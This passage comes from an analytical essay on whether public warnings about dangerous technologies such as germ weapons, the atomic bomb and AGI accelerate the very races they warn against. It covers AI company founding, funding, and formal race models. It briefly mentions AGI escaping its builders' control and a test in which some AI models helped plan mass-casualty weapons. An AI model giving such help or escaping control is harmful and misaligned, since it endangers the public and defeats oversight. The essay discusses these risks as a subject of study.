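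Whether a bomb was possible depended partly on whether uranium released enough spare neutrons when it split. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking him to consider not publishing any such finding because it might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. To make the request, he had to explain why the result mattered. Joliot-Curie was already working on the problem, and his group published evidence of the neutrons in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, had similar results but held their papers back while Szilard and his friends sought a wider agreement not to publish. Joliot-Curie refused to join, and in April his group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons for each split atom.

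That same month, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two scientists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office. They wrote only about the power nuclear physics could offer, saying that it would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any in use, and that the first country to use such an explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage.

In the summer of 1939, Szilard took the opposite approach and went to governments. He and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, enlisted Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction might soon be possible, and that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and set up a committee on uranium.

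The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, but the committee began with about $6,000, and progress was slow until 1941, when a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible. That report probably did more than Einstein's letter to bring about the Manhattan Project, the full-scale effort that began in 1942. Like the letter, the report grew partly out of fear of Germany. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had argued in 1940 that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one.

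Germany never came close to building a bomb. Its army concluded in 1942 that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the project shrank to a modest effort to build a reactor. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. He and Szilard were right that Germany had begun work, but they overestimated its chance of succeeding. By the time the Americans knew Germany was not close, they had nearly built a bomb themselves, and they used it against Japan.

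### What the silence gave away

Szilard's campaign for secrecy eventually succeeded. In 1940, American physicists and journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. The withheld results included the finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans, but the Americans did keep a useful measurement from them.

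American researchers could not hide that they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals and found that papers on fission had disappeared, along with the names of the leading American researchers. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

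Flyorov's inference was correct, but his letter was only one reason the Soviet Union acted. Its spies had reported on the British work in 1941. The government resumed uranium research in September 1942 but made the bomb a top priority only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

In Bostrom's terms, the secrecy reduced a data hazard but created an attention hazard. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt also drew attention, since he included little physics but explained which physics deserved money. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, where bad actors learn which approaches experts think are dangerous when someone tries to suppress a result late and publicly. Rivals could draw the same conclusion if an AI company suddenly stopped publishing.

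### How closely these cases resemble AGI

The table compares the cases with AGI on three points that affect how dangerous a warning is.

| Case | Did the listener want to do harm? | Did the weapon threaten its owner? | Who could act on the idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1932 | Yes, to enemies in war | Yes, through infection | States with good laboratories |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999 | Yes, to as many people as possible | Mainly through accidents and retaliation | Many could try, but few had the skill |
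| United States, 1939 | Mainly wanted protection from Germany | Mainly through retaliation | A few large industrial states |
| AGI | Mostly no | Yes, if it escapes control | A few companies and governments, perhaps more later |

Al-Qaeda is the best-documented case of a warning that backfired, but also the least like AGI. Roosevelt is a closer match for the people who might build AGI, including those who now propose a Manhattan Project for it. But Einstein's letter warned him that Germany might get the bomb, and building one first was a sensible response that didn't require ignoring any part of the letter. By contrast, a minister who hears that AGI could escape its own builders has been told that building it first may not protect her.

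The Manhattan Project's physicists briefly faced a danger of this kind. In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, including the bomb's builders. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the work went on. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AGI. Even so, a risk to the owner doesn't always deter people. Japan used Ishii's germs despite the risk that they would infect its own soldiers, which reportedly happened in 1942.

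The number of people who could act on an idea affects how much a warning gives away. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing an easily discovered idea does little harm if the only likely bad actors are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already or would find it themselves. If there are many unskilled bad actors, publicising even an obvious idea can be risky, since many of them would never have thought of it.

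The atomic bomb fits the first situation, because physicists in several countries saw within months of the discovery of fission that it might lead to a weapon. The warnings mostly affected how soon governments paid attention. Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced AI, and they employ people who have thought about AGI for years. A public warning is unlikely to tell those people anything new, but it might get them a larger budget.

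This could change as the technology becomes cheaper. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more hazardous when a technique it depends on is about to fall sharply in price. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now be lowering the barriers that defeated al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo. He cites a test of 27 AI models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third gave real help with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. The same words from Cohen on television might therefore be more dangerous today than in 1997. Likewise, if AGI became much cheaper to build, warnings about its power would reach more people who could act on them.

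### Warnings that led to restraint

Lewis and colleagues chose Japan and al-Qaeda to illustrate how disclosure can backfire, so these examples don't show that warnings and bans usually do harm. In other cases, warnings and bans have led people to hold back.

The Geneva Protocol's ban encouraged Ishii but restrained France, which already had a germ weapons programme. France ratified the protocol in 1926 and limited its research from 1927 to 1934 because of that commitment. It expanded the work again in 1935 as relations with Germany deteriorated.

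Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, argues that by making chemical and germ warfare illegitimate, the Protocol laid the foundations for later agreements to eliminate the weapons. In 1972, governments concluded the Biological Weapons Convention, which also bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, however, calls the Protocol a qualified success at best. It notes that Italy used mustard gas in Abyssinia in 1935, that the 1972 Convention has no compulsory inspections, and that deterrence and technical difficulties may also explain why countries have seldom used these weapons.

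Scientists' warnings have also interrupted research. In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't spread easily between humans. An American advisory board recommended against publishing either Fouchier's paper or a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, and a moratorium on this kind of influenza research followed. The moratorium was mostly temporary, but new rules for vetting such experiments before funding them remained in place after it. Would-be attackers may also have learned about the work from the controversy, although Lewis and colleagues describe no attacker who pursued it.

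An alarming result can also encourage defensive work. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, let it kill vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could use the same method to make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. But some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted efforts to develop drugs against smallpox.

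Caution about publishing can get in the way of such work. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from malicious people, because no antitoxin seemed to work against the toxin. As a result, fewer groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories later received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for others to discover that the danger was smaller than it looked.

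These cases can't show how often warnings backfire, because nobody has a complete list of warnings and what followed them. Backfires look more common than they are because weapons programmes leave behind laboratories, documents and victims, while a government that hears a warning and decides not to build a weapon may leave no trace. But some backfires must also be missing from the record. Historians know how al-Zawahiri became interested in germ weapons only because a looter sold a computer to a journalist, and other people may have followed the same reasoning without leaving a message about it.

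## Whether warnings helped to start and fund the AI companies

The founders of the leading AI companies left a fuller record of their motives than most people who start weapons programmes, partly because two of them went to court. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the boldest claim about those motives in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who has warned for about two decades that AGI could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

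Smoking Robot, a newsletter that reproduced the post, described it as Altman's retort to a critic. By 2021, Yudkowsky had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done mattered much by comparison. He also complained that the launch had wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation and started a quarrel over who should have AGI. Neither man is a neutral source, but other records survive for each company.

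### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, gave a lecture in 2009 predicting that superintelligence would arrive around 2030. *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026) is an interview with the journalist who wrote about Legg's co-founder, and in it Mallaby called this lecture the cause of DeepMind's founding. Near the end of the lecture, Legg said with an excited smile that such machines would be threatening and would do things people couldn't control. An audience member asked for the antidote, and Legg giggled and asked how anyone would stop it.

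He was building it the next year. Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of another interview with Mallaby. But Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17, so the lecture probably did more to help him find a partner than to inspire his ambition.

DeepMind's founders found their first investor through people who worried about AGI. In 2006, Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the prospect of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, ran it. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Mallaby's biography, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, then paid about $2 million for half the company. *The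 Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, excerpted in WIRED, also traces DeepMind's start to Thiel's connection with Yudkowsky.

The introduction and the money are well documented, but the idea that a warning persuaded Thiel is an inference. Mallaby and a review of his biography give reasons for the investment other than fear of AGI. Mallaby told Ferriss that Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, fell in love with Hassabis and fought for the investment, while Thiel saw an entrepreneur who would never quit. The review, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Book review*, adds that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was contrarian.

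Thiel had been paying for Yudkowsky's work for years and must have known about the claim that AGI would be dangerous. He has since turned against it. In a 2025 lecture, according to Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". The lecture is poor evidence of what he thought in 2010, so it doesn't establish that he was like Karnofsky's friend, who accepted that AGI would be powerful and dropped the rest of the argument.

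Yudkowsky's best-documented service to DeepMind was therefore an introduction. A conference solely about the benefits of superintelligence could have brought the same people together. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of a warning leading to investment. Yudkowsky's writings convinced him in 2009 that AGI might destroy humanity, and he then invested in DeepMind, hoping to influence how carefully it worked. Musk's belief that AGI was dangerous also led him to invest, and he said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI.

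### An AGI builder who had heard it all

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher for whom Legg had once worked, shows that someone can know the danger claim thoroughly and still reject it. He had spoken at the Singularity Summits and thought they had played a major part in advancing society's thinking about the future. But in a 2010 essay carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

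He reconstructed the argument because he couldn't find it clearly written down, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject. As he understood it, a mind picked at random would be unlikely to care about people, human values are so fragile that getting them slightly wrong would be disastrous, and an AGI would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. He found the claim about random minds plausible. He doubted that values are so fragile, and he expected progress toward human-level AI to be gradual enough for researchers to study early systems.

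Goertzel agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he thought that showing a disaster to be possible was very different from showing it to be likely. He also considered the people who would die while researchers delayed. When commenters told him that building AGI without being certain it was safe was like committing the Holocaust, he answered that refusing to build it would be like killing his grandmother, since AGI could cure diseases.

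Karnofsky thought the friend reacted that way because the danger is hard to grasp. Goertzel understood the danger being described but disagreed, so a fuller explanation might not have changed his mind. He is weak evidence that warnings lead people to build AGI, though, because he was already trying to build it before the Summits began. He did get money from the worried side. In 2008, the Singularity Institute helped his company pay for the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and Goertzel called this help instrumental in launching it. The Institute later dropped OpenCog, and by 2010 its own researchers were avoiding practical work on AGI because they took the danger seriously.

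### OpenAI

Musk and Altman had both read arguments that AI was dangerous before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended the same book on his blog in early 2015, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky for reading drafts. The post also discussed benefits, and NonZero Newsletter points out that Altman hoped a superintelligence might help people upload themselves into computers and live forever.

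In January 2015, people building AI, such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, met Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and others worried about its dangers at a conference in Puerto Rico. According to a speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the two groups had mostly not talked before, and each had thought the other crazy or reckless. Yudkowsky was probably referring to this contact between the groups when he accused OpenAI's founders of wrecking cooperation.

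On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the staff. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file. The Tech Emails Files show that within a month Altman was proposing to create the first general AI.

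Altman begins his email by considering whether AI could be stopped, and within three sentences he proposes building it, because he is certain that somebody else would. In the incentive model, a listener who is that sure about his rival gains nothing from restraint, however bad a disaster would be. Altman gave no reason for his certainty. Once OpenAI existed, Google could be equally certain that a rival would build AI.

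Musk told much the same story under oath after suing Altman and OpenAI for abandoning the non-profit mission. He testified in April 2026 that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that this was the reason OpenAI existed. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all". Musk had a reason to emphasise his concern for humanity, because he needed the jury to see OpenAI as a charity founded on that concern. Altman's email is better evidence, because he wrote it before there were any grounds for a lawsuit.

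By 2017, the founders' private letters were mostly about who would control AGI. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator. They shared that fear, but objected that Musk's plan for OpenAI would let Musk become one instead. This argument closely fits Karnofsky's competition frame, since a fear that machines might escape everyone's control would have applied to OpenAI's AGI as much as to Google's.

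In the same records, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns had driven their decisions, and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Brockman had asked himself in his notes that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", an entry that Fortune (2026) calls Musk's most damaging exhibit. These records date from two years after the founding, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's later turn towards profit than of why the company began. Altman told an interviewer that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025). If he remembered the year correctly, he wanted to build AGI before he wrote to Musk about stopping it.

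A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, so the verdict doesn't settle any of this. The claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI rests mainly on a tweet Altman wrote eight years later, and the ideas could easily have reached Altman and Musk through Bostrom's book.

Worried donors also supported OpenAI after it was founded. In 2017, Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, hoping to improve its approach to safety. Musk gave at least $38 million before he left in 2018. He now thinks the venture backfired. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports him conceding that founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the people who founded Anthropic, sped up the race.

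### Anthropic

Nobody needed to advertise AGI to the founders of Anthropic, because they already believed it would be powerful and dangerous. Amodei had been publishing on AI safety since 2016. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after helping to build GPT-3, then the most capable language model. They concluded that careful people should build the most advanced models themselves, so that they could study the risks and influence how other companies behaved.

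A quarrel also contributed to the founders' departure. The News International reports Musk as saying that they left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, although Musk was hardly impartial about Altman. Distrust explains why they resigned, but the danger claim better explains why they started another AI company instead of working on something else.

It also helps to explain who funded the company. Tallinn led the first large investment in 2021. The biggest backer of the next round was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader and prominent supporter of work on existential risk, who later went to prison for fraud. Tallinn had doubts about his own investment, and told the news site Semafor in 2023 that a company focused on safety was a great thing to have, but that funding one was also proliferation.

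Anthropic's concern about safety helped its business. Mallaby told Ferriss that the company had looked like a kooky laboratory three years earlier, but that a culture which didn't sound designed to win had put it in the lead. He said its employees tend to stay, while those at other companies leave for higher pay. If he is right, warnings can speed up AGI even without attracting new investors, by giving capable people a reason to stay at one company and work hard.

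### Whether the money would have come anyway

People who worried about AGI were early and sometimes leading funders, but the three largest payments in the table below came from big technology companies. The table lists only some of the main payments.

| Year | Who paid | Company | Amount | Was worry about AGI a known motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founders Fund | DeepMind | About $2 million | Unclear |
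| 2014 | Google | DeepMind (purchase) | $650 million | No |
| 2015–18 | Musk | OpenAI | At least $38 million | Yes |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Yes |
| 2019 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $1 billion | No |
| 2021 | Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Yes, for some |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | Anthropic | $580 million | Yes, for some |
| 2023 | Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | No |

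The big companies had a reason to fund AI that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. In 2012, Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought their tiny company within months for a reported $44 million, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. The LessWrong *Book review* says that by late 2012 Thiel already considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to keep backing, and finds the second complaint bizarre. After buying DeepMind, Google spent nearly $10 billion on its research over ten years, about 5,000 times Founders Fund's first investment.

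However, comparing the sums understates how much the early money mattered, because investors in 2010 and even 2014 wanted products. Hassabis's backers kept asking him what he would sell, which he thought showed that they didn't understand AGI. Investors' interest in image recognition did not yet extend to AGI. Without the few people who took AGI seriously, DeepMind might have run out of money or become an ordinary software company, and its researchers might have pursued AGI years later inside Google.

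OpenAI's effect on the timing is easier to see. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily to scaling, which means training larger models on more data to make them more capable. DeepMind underestimated this approach around 2019 and fell behind. Google also hesitated to release a chatbot that made things up. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced Google to respond. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public had tolerated false answers far better than Google expected.

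Somebody would very likely have scaled up language models without OpenAI, since the transformer was public and chips kept improving. But it might have taken one to several years longer, with fewer companies competing. The warnings probably influenced who built advanced AI and how soon more than whether anyone built it.

### Whether worried builders are safer builders

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears think he should be pleased with the result. They argue that somebody was going to build AGI, and that without him it might have been a hedge fund or an advertising company whose managers had never considered the danger. DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of the company's sale to Google in 2014, and the terms ruled out weapons work and called for an independent committee to oversee AGI. Founders who had never worried about AGI seem unlikely to have bargained for those terms.

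Such promises have lasted less well than the companies. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the military commitment. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, and in June 2026 he was worrying publicly about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. However, a company less worried about AI might not have had a safety board at all.

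The founders' concern could also make a truce between the companies easier. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Altman quickly backed him, and OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) describes wide suspicion of their motives. But executives who had never believed in the danger would have had less reason to start working together.

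The worried founders reduced the risk only if their greater care outweighed the effect of the competition they added. Suppose Google working alone would have had a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a more careful company with a 10% chance enters, and each is equally likely to reach AGI first, the average risk falls to 15%. But if the rivalry makes both companies hurry, and this adds more than five percentage points to the risk at each, everybody would have been safer with Google alone. Nobody knows the real figures, but Musk could have been right that Page was careless and still have made things worse.

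The problem grows when each new founder reasons the same way. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, and Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. At most one of them can be the safest, but all of them added to the competition. In October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about making it harder for new efforts to get funded, in an email from the trial that Willison quotes. A company might want that either to limit a dangerous race or to keep a market to itself.

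### Whether the danger talk is marketing

Some critics think the companies talk about danger because it sells their products. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described a version of this as "criti-hype", in which critics help to advertise a technology because they accept a company's inflated claims about it and present them as alarming instead of hopeful. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who predict doom from AI and people who predict paradise as allies, because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful. They think the talk of doom also distracts people from harms that AI is already causing.

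These critics and the people who fear an attention hazard describe almost the same effect, in which a warning spreads belief in AI's power. They disagree about whether the belief is true, and so about whether the warning is an information hazard. The charge that companies warn in order to attract customers is a separate claim, since a sincere warning can also be good publicity. Not everyone in the industry thinks fear helps sales. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, complained in July 2026 that warnings were "scaring" the public, according to a headline in The News International.

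GPT-2 is the critics' best example. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, saying people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Many news outlets ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. It could continue a passage fluently, and it set records on seven of eight tests of predicting text. But it summarised and translated badly, and OpenAI needed ten tries to get its best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that spoke English. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University announced that they had built their own version for about $50,000. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

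OpenAI gained attention by delaying the full release of GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. But Microsoft had a simpler motive, since its chief technology officer had written in June that he was very worried about how far ahead Google was. The delay also drew a good deal of ridicule from other researchers, and OpenAI had described it as an experiment in how to release stronger models later. GPT-2 itself posed little danger, so critics were right that the publicity exaggerated it, though any who concluded that its successors would also be harmless were wrong.

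Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes their case much harder to defend. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Mallaby told Ferriss that it could penetrate almost anything, from web browsers to bank accounts. Outside tests supported a narrower claim. The UK AI Security Institute noted in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that the model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Experts had missed the attack in two years of review. HAWK's designers, who had no interest in promoting Anthropic, withdrew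 their scheme the next day.

Anthropic could profit from this warning too. Businesses want the best security software, and Mallaby suggested that restricting the supply of a model might raise its price. But Anthropic also gave up sales by holding Mythos Preview back and lost some control over its own product. In Mallaby's account, the Trump administration took office determined to leave AI alone, but once it realised what the model could do, it in effect took over deciding who could use it. Software makers gained time to repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Rival AI companies also benefited by learning that a model this capable was possible.

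## How governments hear claims about AGI's power

Karnofsky worried most about listeners in and around governments, and the way governments divide up their work helps to explain why. Defence ministry staff compare arsenals, estimate what a rival will have in five years and ask for money to stay ahead. If they hear that AGI could overpower any army, they know that responding is their job and what to recommend. They have a harder time responding to a warning that AGI could escape its builders and harm every country at once, because there is no enemy to deter and it isn't clear which department should take charge.

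Governments can also easily lose the people who take charge of such a danger. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025, President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees. These included most of the government's AI staff, among them people working on AI safety.

Many officials also think that developing AI quickly makes their country safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) connects this belief to an old theory that a country with overwhelming power rarely has to fight. It quotes Vice President JD Vance, who argued in Paris that American leadership would protect American AI in a world of "weaponized AI". This reasoning may be sound when the concern is China, but getting ahead doesn't prevent an AI accident.

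An official can also accept that AGI is both powerful and dangerous and still decide to build it. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, American leaders think they have a 90% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one. They consider that outcome equally disastrous for the United States whether or not China controls the system. They decide to build because that carries a 10% chance of ruin for their country, compared with 20% if they hold back.

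The result is different for humanity as a whole. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the Americans hold back, the chance that a superintelligence escapes is 10% of 20%, or 2%, compared with 10% if they build. Building therefore halves the risk to their country but makes the risk to everybody five times as large. The physicist Arthur Compton put humanity first when he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, advice that would go well beyond a defence official's job.

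### What decisive strategic advantage adds

The American leaders in the example fear that a Chinese superintelligence would put their country at China's mercy. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition, which requires enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination".

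A country can usually adopt a technology later than its neighbours and still benefit from it, as happened with electricity. But if AGI gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, that country could stop all the others from catching up, so even a month's delay for safety tests might let a rival win permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this gives the competition an end point. Countries also compete over economic growth, but people don't talk of a race to a particular GDP, because no level of GDP would end the competition.

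Even a very powerful AI might not provide such an advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that an AI might dominate rivals fifteen steps behind it but not rivals one step behind. A leader could struggle to get that far ahead if other countries can steal its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies had generally reached only the second or third of five levels of security, and that only the fifth would reliably prevent theft by a well-resourced state.

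People who hear a warning that AGI could take over the world by itself may overlook these conditions and assume that any government controlling it could do the same. Bostrom's book was largely a warning about losing control of AI, but it also gave advocates of racing their most useful concept.

### What happens when teams know who is ahead

Bostrom also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a formal model of several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

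The winner's safety is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how careful the teams would be with different amounts of information. Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The leader is secure only if

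s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 without losing the lead, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak teams cut corners on safety. A careless team then wins only if all the others are even weaker. If teams don't even know their own capability, they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them, and they all choose the same level of safety.

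The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to four races. The wide range of capabilities is 0 to 2, and the narrow range is 0 to 0.5. The percentages are chances of disaster within the model, not estimates of real-world risk.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, wide range | 0% | 33% | 42% |
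| Two teams, half enmity, wide range | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, half enmity, narrow range | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity, wide range | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues call this knowledge an information hazard, because the teams would be better off without it. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can reduce the risk, as it does in the third row.

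They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today anyone can compare the leading models on public tests, so the companies at least are much closer to the last column.

A general warning about AGI doesn't reveal who is ahead, so it is not the hazard in this model, but it could still make the race more dangerous. An official who comes to believe that AGI can give a decisive strategic advantage will think a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster, which pushes enmity towards 1. Rendall and colleagues quote writers who draw a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

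### A race the leader can lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. In the two-country model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), the country with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a quantity called decisiveness determines how much a small lead matters. When decisiveness is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a country about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95%.

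In both models, enmity increases the risk, and countries are at least as safe when they don't know their own capabilities as when they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when races are highly decisive and enmity is high, countries are more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities.

They differ about races in which luck matters more. In one example with high enmity, knowing a rival's capability becomes safer than not knowing it once decisiveness falls below 6. Countries have less reason to compete if they discover a large gap between them, and more reason to cut corners if they discover a small one. But cutting corners gains a country little when luck may decide the outcome anyway, so the first effect outweighs the second. An intelligence report that China is two months behind could therefore do harm or good, depending on how reliably a two-month lead brings victory.

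Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, accurately showed that the two countries were closely matched, which also made the Americans hurry. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear bombs in secret without setting off a race.

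These cases show that news of a rival's progress can change how fast a country works. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because a badly built satellite endangered at most the people near the launch pad.

Under the model, a warning might also do harm without mentioning a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that countries that expect rapid, predictable progress probably also believe that small leads are decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the estimates narrowed, American spending rose until the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP in 1944. An official who hears that AGI is two years away might similarly conclude that there is no time for precautions.

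### When talk of a race comes first

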